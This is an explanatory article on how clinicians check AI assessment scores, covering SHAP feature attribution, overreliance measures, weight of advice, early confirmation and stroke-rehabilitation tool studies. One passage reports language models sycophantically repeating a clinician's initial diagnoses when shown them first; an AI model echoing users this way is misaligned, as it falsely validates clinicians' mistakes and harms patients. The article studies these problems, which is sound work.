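# How clinicians review AI assessment scores: feature evidence, early confirmation and overreliance

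## Assessment scores, feature evidence and how reliance is measured

An AI assessment score is a computer model's rating or prediction for one patient, which a clinician sees before making the final decision. It might be a grade for how well a stroke survivor moves an arm, the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, or the chance that a person with advanced cancer is close to death. Researchers are interested in these scores partly because expert assessment takes time that clinicians often don't have. Clinicians keep the final decision because the models make mistakes, but this only works as a safeguard if clinicians notice those mistakes.

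To help clinicians review a score, many developers show feature evidence beside it, meaning the measured inputs that influenced the score most. A therapist who sees that a grade rests mainly on how far the elbow bent can compare that with the patient's movement. But the same display can also make it easier for the therapist to accept the score, or to confirm an opinion formed before looking at the display. Researchers have tested both possibilities with therapists, psychologists, pathologists and physicians, and their results depend considerably on how they defined overreliance.

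### The cup-to-mouth task

A task from stroke rehabilitation will serve as a running example. A stroke survivor raises a wrist to the mouth as if drinking from a cup, and a therapist watches and rates range of motion and compensation. Range of motion is how close the wrist comes to the mouth. Compensation is the use of joints that the movement doesn't need, such as hitching up the shoulder or leaning the trunk backward to get the hand higher.

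Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment*, worked out a scoring guide with therapists, starting from established clinical tests:

| Score | Range of motion | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no movement | Noticeable in more than two joints |
| 1 | Less than halfway to the target | Noticeable in one joint |
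| 2 | Reaches the target | None |

Read literally, the guide has no row for an arm that gets three quarters of the way to the mouth, or for a patient who compensates with exactly two joints. Therapists have to settle such cases from experience. One told Lee and colleagues that "there is no exact single normality for assessment", and others said they look at the unaffected arm first and use it as the patient's own standard. Assessment is also slow. During a session the researchers observed, the therapist kept moving to the front, back and side of the patient to collect evidence. Therapists said they carry out a full assessment only every two or three months.

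### From video to score

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, built a scoring tool for this task and tested it with therapists and laypeople. They used 300 videos of 15 stroke survivors, who each made the movement ten times with each arm.

The recordings came from a Kinect v2, a Microsoft depth camera whose software estimates the three-dimensional positions of a person's joints 30 times a second. A three-second movement therefore yields 90 sets of coordinates. Because the estimates jitter, Lee and colleagues smoothed them in their 2020 system with a moving average over five frames, about a sixth of a second.

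Raw coordinates are a poor basis for a grade, so the next step turns them into kinematic features, measurements of movement that a therapist could in principle recognise. For range of motion, these include the angles of the elbow and shoulder and the distance from wrist to head. For compensation, they include how far the head, spine and shoulder have moved from their starting positions. Lee and colleagues reduced each measurement from one value per frame to five numbers for the whole movement: the maximum, minimum, range, average and standard deviation. "RangeElbowFlexion", one of the labels on Lee and Chew's screen, is the difference between the elbow's most and least bent positions.

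The features then go into a neural network, which outputs a score of 0, 1 or 2. The network is made of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs as close as possible to the grades that a therapist gave the same videos. Lee and Chew settled on small networks, with one layer of 256 units for range of motion and two layers of 16 units each for compensation.

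They trained the networks on 14 patients, tested them on the fifteenth, and repeated this until each patient had been left out once. This is the right test for a clinic, where the next patient is always new. It is also a hard test with so few patients, because two patients can fall short in quite different ways. In the 2020 recordings, two patients both raised the shoulder, but one also rotated the trunk and the other leaned backward. A network can easily miss a way of compensating that was not in its training data.

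*Frame-Level Real-Time Assessment of Stroke Rehabilitation Exercises from Video-Level Labeled Data* (2025) describes models that detect compensation in individual frames, using data from 18 patients and five exercises, so that a tool could point to the moment when the trunk tips. *Markerless Motion Capture in Routine Clinical Upper Limb Assessments* (2026) applies camera measurement to ordinary clinical testing. It compares combined measures of range, speed and compensation with the grades from 0 to 3 that clinicians give on a standard arm test. Therapists using these newer methods would still see scores that may be wrong.

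### What feature evidence contains

Lee and Chew chose the features to display with SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution. Feature attribution divides a model's output for one patient among the inputs, so that each input gets a share of the credit or blame. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that several earlier methods had the same additive form:

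score = base value + sum of feature contributions

The base value is the model's average output, the prediction for a patient about whom nothing is known. Each feature's contribution raises or lowers the prediction from there, and the base value plus all the contributions equals the model's output for that patient.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that the output is the network's estimated probability that a movement deserves a 2 for range of motion, and that the average output is 0.50. The range of elbow bend contributes 0.20, the closest distance between wrist and head contributes 0.12, and the angle of the upper arm takes off 0.04:

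0.50 + 0.20 + 0.12 - 0.04 = 0.78

The contributions are calculated by imagining that the model receives the features one at a time. If the elbow comes first, it raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.76, a gain of 0.26. If the wrist distance comes first, it raises the prediction to 0.68, and the elbow then adds only 0.14, because a well-bent elbow and a wrist near the head provide some of the same information. The elbow's contribution is the average of 0.26 and 0.14, which is 0.20. The wrist distance adds 0.18 when it comes before the elbow and 0.06 when it comes after, so its contribution is 0.12. The upper arm lowers the prediction by 0.04 wherever it comes in the order.

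For n features the rule is the same average over every possible order:

contribution of feature i = Σ [ |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) - v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. In game theory, the result is called the Shapley value, a way of splitting a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the parts add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

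Lee and Chew showed only the three features with the highest SHAP scores, to avoid overwhelming people. They drew these on a radar chart that compares the patient's affected and unaffected arms, as therapists usually do. The chart shows the measurements but not how much each one contributed to the score. Two therapists who reviewed the 2020 system, which picked its features by a different method, had trouble with the feature names, so "Normalized trajectory distance of spine x" became "Leaning trunk to the side". In one condition, Lee and Chew added counterfactual explanations, which state how the inputs would have to change for the system to give a different score.

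This arithmetic doesn't show that a score is right. Suppose the camera loses the patient's wrist for a moment and the software places it too near the mouth. The network may then return 0.78 for an arm that stopped well short. The contributions will still add up to exactly 0.78, and the wrist distance will still appear as a reason for a high grade, because the contributions only explain how the model calculated the score. To catch the error, the therapist needs evidence from outside the calculation, usually the video.

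*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists some common misreadings. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of that feature's contribution. Another is that the feature with the larger contribution matters more to the underlying condition. Standard attribution supports neither without strong extra assumptions. Some clinical papers now include this caution. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* states that its SHAP values describe the model and don't establish that any feature causes sepsis.

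Contributions also depend on whom the patient is compared with. In a purely linear model with independent features, a contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the comparison group's average. For example, if the weight were 0.01 per degree and a patient's elbow bent through 100 degrees, the elbow would count towards a high grade (+0.20) when compared with stroke survivors who average 80 degrees, but against one (-0.30) when compared with healthy people who average 130 degrees. Sarpong and Commey consider this correct as long as the developer states the reference group, because different groups are used to answer different questions. A therapist who doesn't know the reference group can't tell which question the displayed contribution is meant to answer.

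The explanation of a prediction also depends on the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They warn that a clinical tool can give confident and visually convincing explanations that are systematically misleading.

### Right scores and agreed scores

In these studies, a score counts as right if it matches a reference judgement and wrong otherwise. For the stroke videos, the reference judgements came from a single therapist, who had tested the patients in person and rated the recordings without seeing any AI output. Because the scoring guide has gaps, a competent colleague would probably have defended a few of the scores counted as wrong.

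The usual measure of the match is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of movements given a certain grade that deserved it, and recall is the share of movements deserving that grade that received it. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

Lee and Chew's network reached an average F1 of 0.9285 for range of motion and 0.7867 for compensation. A therapist using it can therefore expect more errors on compensation, where the movement faults are more varied and often subtler.

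Researchers also use F1 to measure how closely clinicians agree with one another, with one clinician's grades as the reference. *Designing Personalized Interaction of a Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Rehabilitation Therapy* (2020) reports that a model matched a therapist's grades on three exercises with average F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.83, about as well as two therapists matched each other. At that level of agreement, it is hard to tell whether the model's remaining mismatches are errors or ordinary differences of opinion.

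However, a tool can increase agreement among clinicians without making their grades more accurate. For example, seven therapists might watch a movement that the reference therapist graded 1, with four grading it 1 and three grading it 2. If the tool then displays a 2 and all seven adopt it, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. Lee and Chew likewise note that the rise in agreement in their results did not necessarily mean better performance.

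### Four outcomes, and a case that drops out

With a reference in hand, there are four ways for a clinician's final decision to turn out:

| | The score is right | The score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The clinician rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively and found that overreliance and underreliance in this sense were among the most common measures. The table doesn't show what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's score, so it counts a therapist who would have given a 2 anyway as overreliant, along with one who gave up a correct 1 because the screen showed a 2. To distinguish these cases, researchers in 20 of the 22 experiments collected a first judgement before revealing the AI's advice.

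Many studies that collect a person's first judgement count only the cases where it differs from the AI's advice. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that when the two already match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or kept to their own view. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own.

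The two ways of counting can give very different results, and a paper could report either as overreliance. Suppose a therapist sees 20 wrong scores. In 12 cases the therapist's first judgement was right, but in 3 of those the therapist switches to the tool's score. In the other 8, the therapist had already chosen the same wrong grade and keeps it. Counted as in the table, the therapist accepts 11 of the 20 wrong scores, or 55 per cent. Of the 12 cases where the therapist first disagreed with the tool, the therapist gives way in 3, or 25 per cent.

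The 8 cases that separate these figures are false confirmations, in which a wrong first judgement stands because the tool gives the same wrong score. Leaving them out is reasonable when measuring how far the tool changed people's minds, but a poor choice when testing whether a second opinion catches mistakes, because the matching score made these mistakes look safer. Raees and Papangelis list the broader combination (first judgement, advice and final decision all wrong) and show that one common approach to measuring reliance has no category for it. Their combination is slightly too broad, because with three grades a therapist's 0 and a tool's 1 can both be wrong when the reference is 2, even though the tool has not confirmed the therapist's judgement.

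Another reason for care with this literature is that therapists and physicians make up a small part of the evidence. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, mostly crowd workers doing tasks outside any profession.

### Why a wrong score gets through

Overreliance is an outcome that several habits of mind can produce. Suppose the reference therapist graded a movement 1 for range of motion, but the tool displays a 2.

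Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. A therapist with this habit sees the 2 and doesn't replay the video. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of resulting error, adopting wrong output without checking it and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. To isolate the bias, they count only the cases where wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement.

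Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits an existing belief, which may have nothing to do with the AI. For example, a therapist who thought the movement looked complete may study the large elbow bend on the radar chart and pass over the wrist distance. Rosbach and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias on that basis, treating confirmation bias as selective processing of information and automation bias as undue reliance on the algorithm. The two can be hard to tell apart in a clinic, because a therapist who accepts a score of 2 looks the same to an observer in either case.

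Lee and Chew describe therapists' "early confirmation", which means settling on a hypothesis because some of the evidence fits it, before testing the alternatives. A therapist confirms early if they see the elbow measurement, take it as support for a 2 and move on to the next patient. In analytical review, by contrast, the clinician tests the score against evidence that could show it to be wrong, in this case by checking the last frames of the video to see whether the wrist reached the mouth. Some designers try to encourage this with a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting an output, such as hiding the score until the user has entered a first judgement.

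Anchoring occurs when a value seen earlier influences a later judgement. The anchor can be the tool's score or the clinician's own first guess. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as a facet of automation bias, but the clinician usually moves only part of the way towards the advice, and counting acceptances and rejections doesn't capture that partial shift.

### The weight of advice

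When judgements are numbers on a fine scale, researchers can measure the pull directly. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between first judgement and advice that the final judgement covers:

weight of advice = (final - first) / (advice - first)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells. The AI's figure is 60, and the pathologist settles on 50. The weight is (50 - 40) / (60 - 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist didn't move, and a weight of 1 means full adoption of the advice. Someone who reacts against the advice and drops to 35 gets a negative weight, and someone who overshoots to 65 gets more than 1. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can hide the true size of the effect. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside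 down, which would turn the 0.5 here into 2.)

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. Clinicians seem to give algorithms a weight near the top of this range. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), general practitioners assessing hypothetical cancer patients gave a risk calculator about as much weight as their own judgement. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians moved on average 44 per cent of the way towards advice from an algorithm and 31 per cent towards advice from another clinician.

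The standard deviation for the algorithm's advice in that trial was 0.36, nearly as large as the mean, so clinicians' responses varied widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats Soll and Larrick's warning that a mean weight may hide a mixture of strategies. If half of a group ignores the advice and half adopts it outright, the mean is 0.5 even though nobody compromised. The weight also doesn't measure accuracy. Moving halfway towards a score gives 0.5 whether that score is right or wrong, so a separate comparison with the reference is needed to tell whether the move helped.

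The measure suits tumour percentages better than stroke grades. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, a therapist who starts at 1 and sees an AI score of 2 can only stay at 1, switch to 2 or drop to 0, so the measure can't show partial influence.

On any scale, the weight is undefined when the advice equals the first judgement, because the formula then divides by zero. If a pathologist and the machine both give 40, the pathologist's judgement drops out of the average, even if the correct figure is 70.

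## The case that feature evidence lets therapists check a score

Suppose a therapist would grade a movement 1 for range of motion, but the tool displays a 2. If the tool shows only the number, the therapist can keep the 1, switch to the 2 or rewatch the whole video, and the number doesn't help them choose. Now suppose the tool adds that the grade depends mostly on how close the wrist came to the head. The therapist can check the gap at the end of the movement. If the wrist stopped well short, the tool's measurement is wrong and its score probably is too. If the wrist reached the mouth, the therapist's own grade was wrong.

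The main argument for feature evidence is that each measurement makes a narrower claim than a score, about one joint in one movement, so a therapist can compare it with the video or with what they know of the patient. For example, an old injury might explain a raised shoulder that the tool counts as compensation. Missing measurements can also be informative. If a therapist saw the trunk tip sideways but finds no trunk measurement behind a high compensation grade, they have a reason to doubt the grade. Some legal rules for clinical software assume that clinicians can review the basis of a score in this way.

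The argument holds even if feature attribution is wrong about the patient, as long as the displayed measurements lead the therapist to places where an error would be visible.

### What therapists asked for

The stroke tool described above grew out of requests from therapists. Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2020) held interviews and focus groups with nine therapists from five rehabilitation centres for *Co-Design and Evaluation of an Intelligent Decision Support System*, the published version of their stroke study. None of the centres used any technology to manage stroke rehabilitation, and one therapist said they had given up on a system because it took too long to set up.

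When these therapists were unsure of a grade, they filmed the patient and watched the recording later, or they asked a colleague. They wanted a tool that could do some of the colleague's work. One asked for an "alternative assessment" against which to validate their own, though it is unclear from the interviews whether "validate" meant testing that assessment or just getting support for it. Others wanted measurements, such as how far the shoulder rises, so that they could detect small changes over time and discuss them with colleagues. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, describes similar wishes in other specialties. It says that clinicians expect to see what drove a particular patient's risk score as well as what generally matters, and that those in intensive care want to see the change in the patient that led to a prediction.

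Lee and colleagues displayed a three-feature radar chart, like the one in Lee and Chew's later tool, beside the video and the score. They also included still images of the patient at the moments when the charted features occurred, such as the point of greatest elbow bend, and graphs that traced the shoulder, elbow and wrist through the movement. The still images are particularly important for the argument because they link a measurement to a picture of the patient for the therapist.

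The system chose its features separately for each patient, so a patient who leans backward could get a different chart from one who rotates the trunk. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For each recording, the program could either look up one more feature or stop and give a grade. The penalty was 0.01 for each feature and 1 for a wrong grade, so another feature was worth looking up only if it lowered the chance of a wrong grade by more than one percentage point. The model matched the reference therapist with an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a model that used the same features for everyone. Two therapists matched each other with an F1 of 0.76.

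### A score with and without its reasons

Lee and colleagues then compared three versions of the screen, which showed the video alone, the video with the predicted scores, or the video with both the scores and the analysis. Seven therapists from four centres, with 1 to 21 years of experience in stroke rehabilitation, each graded 45 videos, 15 with each version. The videos showed patients bringing a cup to the mouth, reaching for a light switch and moving a cane forward. The therapists graded smoothness, range of motion and compensation. The researchers gave each version a group of patients with similar abilities and randomised the order.

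| Average result | Video only | Video and score | Video, score and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.55 | 5.73 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 3.83 | 4.73 |
| Effort (lower is easier) | 3.93 | 3.11 | 2.66 |
| Intention to use (1 to 7) | 4.13 | 4.61 | 5.40 |
| Video plays and pauses | 6.45 | 10.16 | 4.25 |
| Seconds spent on the video | 79 | 82 | 47 |
| Seconds spent in total | 79 | 98 | 98 |
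| Agreement among therapists (F1) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The results in the middle column fit the claim that an unexplained score is hard to question. Therapists rated the screen with unexplained scores lowest for usefulness and trust, although the differences in trust were not statistically significant. They also played and paused the video most often with that screen. A plausible explanation is that they doubted a score and looked in the video for what had produced it.

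With the analysis on the screen, the therapists operated the video less than half as often and said finding evidence took less effort. The features and still images may have led them straight to the right moment. But they may also have checked less, since the video is the main evidence that doesn't come from the model's calculation. One therapist described relying more on the analysis and making less effort to search the video for clues. The fall in viewing time is uncertain, because Lee and colleagues called it significant in their preprint but it was not significant in the published analysis.

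The agreement figures are weak evidence that the analysis helped. Agreement rose by about 0.05 between the first screen and the third, but about 0.03 of that came with the score alone. The analysis might have added the remaining 0.02, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.19). Lee and colleagues infer a benefit from the analysis because the improvement over the video was more significant for the third screen than for the second. That inference is weak, because only the direct comparison between the second and third screens tests what the analysis added.

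### Noticing what the model or the clinician missed

The interviews after the experiment support this view better than the averages do. Some therapists began with the radar chart and used the images and graphs to check it, while others began with the graphs. One said the analysis helped them work out whether the system had failed or they had made a mistake themselves.

Another therapist noticed that the system had misjudged compensation in a patient who leaned to the side, and that the analysis didn't include a feature for sideways trunk lean. This is very close to the case the argument describes, because the therapist saw the lean in the video, looked for it among the reasons and drew a conclusion from its absence. The conclusion was reasonable but not certain, because the chart showed only three features and the lean might have been the model's fourth.

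The same therapist came to spend less time checking range of motion and more time checking compensation. This was probably sensible, since Lee and Chew's later network also made more errors on compensation. However, the therapist had judged the system by how often it matched their own assessments, so an error they both made would have counted in the system's favour.

Feature evidence can also show clinicians what they have overlooked. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed five of the nine people who screen patients for an online psychiatric clinic in Denmark. The five, all psychologists, tried out a prototype that used questionnaire answers to predict whether a patient needed treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. One chart listed the features that supported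 the prediction, and another listed those that counted against it.

The researchers invented four patients for the interviews. One patient feared bridges and heights but had low totals on all the questionnaires, and the psychologists usually relied on those totals. The model predicted a specific phobia, mainly because the patient had answered that he had one. "Oh, didn't see that", one psychologist said, and several others were also surprised. They could confirm the answer in the patient's record, so they didn't have to accept the prediction on trust. One psychologist needed only the chart of predicted probabilities to think of a phobia.

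All five regretted that the model didn't use what patients had written in their own words. A list of features can only contain information the model received. If the most important fact is in a letter the model wasn't given, the clinician has to know to look there.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that predicts a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, or the risk of preterm birth in a woman carrying more than one baby. The tool shows how the risk has changed over past visits and ranks the measurements behind it. Clinicians can select a measurement to see its history, and can also read a summary written by a language model.

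The clinicians used this material in different ways. One chief physician noticed that the summary cited digestive disease although the value in the record was zero, which was a definite error. Another chief physician distrusted the tool because it gave more weight to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, than conventional medical knowledge does. This check is less reliable, because an unfamiliar measurement can still be a good predictor and a wrong score can rest on conventional measurements. A third physician said the tool's emphasis on sodium and a hormone she usually paid less attention to "opened up my thinking".

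Zhu and colleagues also had usable screen recordings from 12 clinicians. The nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more often than the three junior ones (2.13 times on average, compared with 0.60) and moved more often between the patient's history and current state. The researchers call this "adversarial verification". It shows that experienced clinicians will examine the evidence when they can. However, three juniors are too few for a firm comparison, and clinicians can inspect a curve without finding an error in it.

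### Correcting the model through its features

Therapists who can find fault with a model's reasons may also be able to correct them. Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2021) built a system that therapists could adjust for each patient. Their paper, *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment*, also reports that agreement among therapists rose from 0.66 to 0.71, but these results come from the 2020 experiment, so they don't count as a replication.

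The new system combined a neural network with a set of rules. Two therapists provided the first 15, such as the rule that a patient completes the cup movement if the wrist gets at least as high as the top of the spine. For each rule, the system divides the patient's measurement by a threshold and caps the result at 1. It then averages the results:

rule score = average of min(measurement / threshold, 1)

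The final score is an average of the rule score and the network's output, each weighted by its F1 score. For this study, Lee and colleagues reduced the grades to two, 1 for normal and 0 for abnormal.

Measurements from one of their screens show how feedback can change a grade. The patient's greatest progress towards the target was 0.30 with the affected arm and 0.88 with the unaffected arm. The greatest elbow bend was 1.00 compared with 0.95, and the greatest distance between elbow and head was 0.68 compared with 0.71. If the therapist makes a rule from each measurement, using the unaffected arm's value as the threshold, the three results are 0.34, 1 and 0.96, which average 0.77. If the therapist then removes the elbow measurements as irrelevant, the rule score falls to 0.34.

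Suppose also that the network's output is 0.55 and that a final score above 0.5 counts as normal. With the F1 scores the two parts had at the start, the network gets a weight of 0.58 and the rules get 0.42:

with all three rules: 0.58 × 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.77 = 0.64

with the target rule alone: 0.58 × 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.34 = 0.46

A therapist's opinion about which measurements matter has changed a grade from normal to abnormal. With the score alone, the therapist could only have overruled the result.

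Five therapists spent 30 minutes each adjusting the system for three patients. They made about nine changes per patient, and on average 7.26 of these added a feature, 1.06 changed a threshold and only 0.33 removed a feature. They evidently found the lists incomplete much more often than they found an item that didn't belong. After the changes, the rules' average F1 against the reference therapist rose from 0.58 to 0.76, and the combined system's rose from 0.83 to 0.91. (The abstract gives the combined system's starting point as 0.8377, but the results imply that this figure belongs to a separate network that used all the features.)

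This is good evidence that therapists can use named features to pass on what they know. It is weaker evidence that they can recognise a wrong score unaided, because the interface showed them how each change would affect the model's performance, for example that including a certain feature would improve it by 17 per cent. Calculating such a figure presumably requires reference grades, which a clinic doesn't have for a new patient. Lee and colleagues also didn't test therapists without these hints, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from clinical judgement.

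### What can rise when the score is wrong

Most of these results could look just as good if the scores were wrong. Therapists may prefer a screen because it saves effort, and they may agree more because they have all adopted the same mistaken grade. Lee and colleagues had reference grades for the patients' recordings but reported how well the seven therapists agreed with one another, not how well they matched those grades.

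Trust has a similar problem. Kelly and colleagues measured how trust formed but not whether the psychologists' decisions were accurate, and they gave the psychologists no figures on the model's accuracy. One participant said their trust had grown because the model agreed with them, then added, "But who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may speed up reliance and also "seed confirmation bias".

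Zhu and colleagues did measure accuracy. Sixteen clinicians, including some nurses and students, each assessed five cases with the tool and five with a plain summary of the same data. With the tool, their average workload fell from 47 to 42 on a 100-point scale and their confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. Both changes were statistically significant. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, who made 29 correct judgements out of 40 with the tool (72.5 per cent) and 25 without it (62.5 per cent). That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The five senior clinicians went from 14 correct judgements out of 25 to 20, while the three juniors went from 11 out of 15 to 9. These groups are too small to establish that the tool helps seniors or harms juniors, although Zhu and colleagues warn that juniors may rely on it too much.

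Even a clear gain in accuracy would not show that feature evidence helps therapists check a score. The model was right in eight of the ten cases, so a clinician who copied every score would have averaged 80 per cent, the same as the seniors achieved with the tool. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included cases that the model got wrong, but their accuracy figures combine these with the cases it got right. They also did not test the score without an explanation, so any benefit might have come from the score itself.

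Research outside medicine strengthens the objection. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on AI whether or not the AI was correct.

Someone who favours feature evidence can answer some of these objections. Most experiments on reliance have tested novices, who can't check an explanation against years of watching patients move. The therapist who noticed that the sideways lean was missing from the chart, and the physician who found a disease with a recorded value of zero, had knowledge that a crowd worker lacks. Agreement between therapists also has some value in itself. When a patient changes therapists, a rise from 1 to 2 should mean that the arm has improved, not that the new therapist scores more generously. Clinicians will also stop using a tool they find tiresome, and then it can't help them catch errors.

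These are fair replies, but they only show that clinicians could use feature evidence to check scores. To find out whether clinicians do, researchers need an experiment with scores they already know to be right or wrong. Clinicians would enter a first judgement and then see either the score alone or the score with its features. If the features help with checking, the clinicians who see them should accept fewer wrong scores and about as many right ones. If they accept fewer of both, the features may only have made them more suspicious.

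The wrong scores should also include different kinds of error. When the camera has misplaced the wrist, feature evidence has a good chance of helping, because the therapist can see that the displayed distance doesn't match the video. But a model can measure everything correctly and still give the wrong grade because it puts too much weight on the elbow or ignores the trunk. Every measurement the therapist checks will then match the video, which may make the wrong grade look more convincing.

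## The case that feature evidence invites early confirmation

The argument against feature evidence is that it encourages early confirmation. The clinician starts with a hypothesis, takes any displayed feature that fits as support and stops looking. This can happen even when everything on the screen is accurate. For example, a therapist might accept a score of 2 because of a large elbow bend when the elbow did bend and the bend did raise the model's output.

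The trouble is that some of the features will nearly always fit. The software picks them because they contributed most to the score, so a 2 usually comes with measurements that favour a 2, whether or not the patient deserved it. Bayes' rule shows how little such evidence is worth:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the score is right / chance if it is wrong)

Suppose that 80 per cent of a tool's 2s are right. If a large elbow bend appears beside 95 per cent of the right 2s and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, seeing it raises the probability that the score is right from 80 to about 81 per cent. Now suppose the therapist instead replays the end of the video, where the wrist appears to reach the mouth in 95 per cent of the right 2s but only 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The probability rises from 80 to 97 per cent if the wrist gets there and falls to 18 per cent if it stops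 short. These figures are invented, but they show why a therapist who treats the chart as a substitute for the video will be too confident.

### Whose hypothesis the clinician confirms

Sometimes the hypothesis is the clinician's own. A therapist who has already settled on a 2 may use the features to support it, and if the tool has made the same mistake, its agreement falsely confirms the score. The therapist can also find support in the features when the tool disagrees. If the tool displays a 1 because of the wrist distance, the therapist can still point to the elbow bend on the same chart and keep the 2.

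At other times the clinician has no firm view and adopts the score as the hypothesis. The therapist sees the 2, looks at the features to check whether it makes sense, and finds that it does. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions, so a physician who has adopted a wrong score may find it hard to reject.

Keeping these cases apart matters because they need different remedies. Hiding the score at first stops a therapist from adopting it straight away, but it also ensures they have their own judgement to confirm. The cases also look different in the data, because clinicians who confirm their own mistakes don't change their answers.

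The stroke network at least has no access to the grade the therapist has in mind. A language model that is given the clinician's opinion first may simply repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases from *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with AI, the AI's answer contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases when it answered independently, and in 48 per cent when it was given those diagnoses first. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) suggests that this could create a loop in which a clinician's mistake shapes the model's answer, which then seems to validate the mistake.

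### Forward and backward reasoning

Lee and Chew took their idea of early confirmation from *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues reviewed research on human reasoning to work out which explanations an AI tool should give. They call the problem "early closure", though physicians usually call it premature closure.

The review's model of good practice is the hypothetico-deductive method, which medical schools commonly teach. The clinician notices a problem, forms a hypothesis, works out what else should be true if the hypothesis is right, and looks for findings that would show it is wrong. A clinician who checks the end of the cup video for a gap before accepting a score of 2 is doing this kind of test.

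Wang and colleagues contrast two directions of reasoning that earlier researchers had observed in doctors. Experts tended to reason forward, from vital signs and test results to a diagnosis, while novices tended to reason backward, thinking of a diagnosis first and then looking for findings that matched it. Backward reasoning led to more errors, partly because novices knew less and partly because they tried to confirm a wrong hypothesis.

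The hypothetico-deductive method also goes from a hypothesis to findings, so backward reasoning can't be a mistake in itself. Its soundness depends on whether the clinician looks for findings that fit the hypothesis or for findings that don't. A list of the features behind a score makes it almost effortless to find those that fit, but helps little in finding those that don't.

Expertise may also protect doctors less than this account suggests. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) asked 20 doctors and medical students to think aloud as they worked through cases written to trigger particular biases. Participants tended to frame a case as soon as they recognised a pattern, for example as drug-seeking when the patient had a hidden infection. They interpreted later information within that frame and rarely changed their minds. Experienced clinicians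 were prone to the same errors as students.

### Fourteen clinicians and a diagnosis tool

Wang and colleagues used their framework to build a tool that diagnoses patients in intensive care, and tested it with 14 clinicians from a local hospital. The model used 833 features from a patient's first 24 hours, calculated by summarising 17 vital signs and similar measurements with 7 statistics over each of 7 time windows. The screen showed the measurements over time, the predicted risk of each disease, the contribution of each vital sign, and rules describing what would change a prediction. Each clinician had about half an hour to diagnose one or two patients while thinking aloud, and could use as much or as little of the screen as they liked.

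Most of the clinicians avoided the predictions at first. One started with the vital signs because he wanted his own list of possible diagnoses "first instead of being influenced by system prediction". Once they had a hypothesis, they wanted to see the AI's prediction. If it gave a disease a higher risk than they expected, they looked for the measurements responsible and considered whether those were valid. They generally went back to the patient's data to settle the question.

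One clinician (P3) worked in the opposite order. After seeing that the system was accurate on his first patient, he began with the predicted risks for his second, then looked at the features behind them, and reached wrong diagnoses. If the argument is right, a clinician who adopts the score as the hypothesis would follow this sequence.

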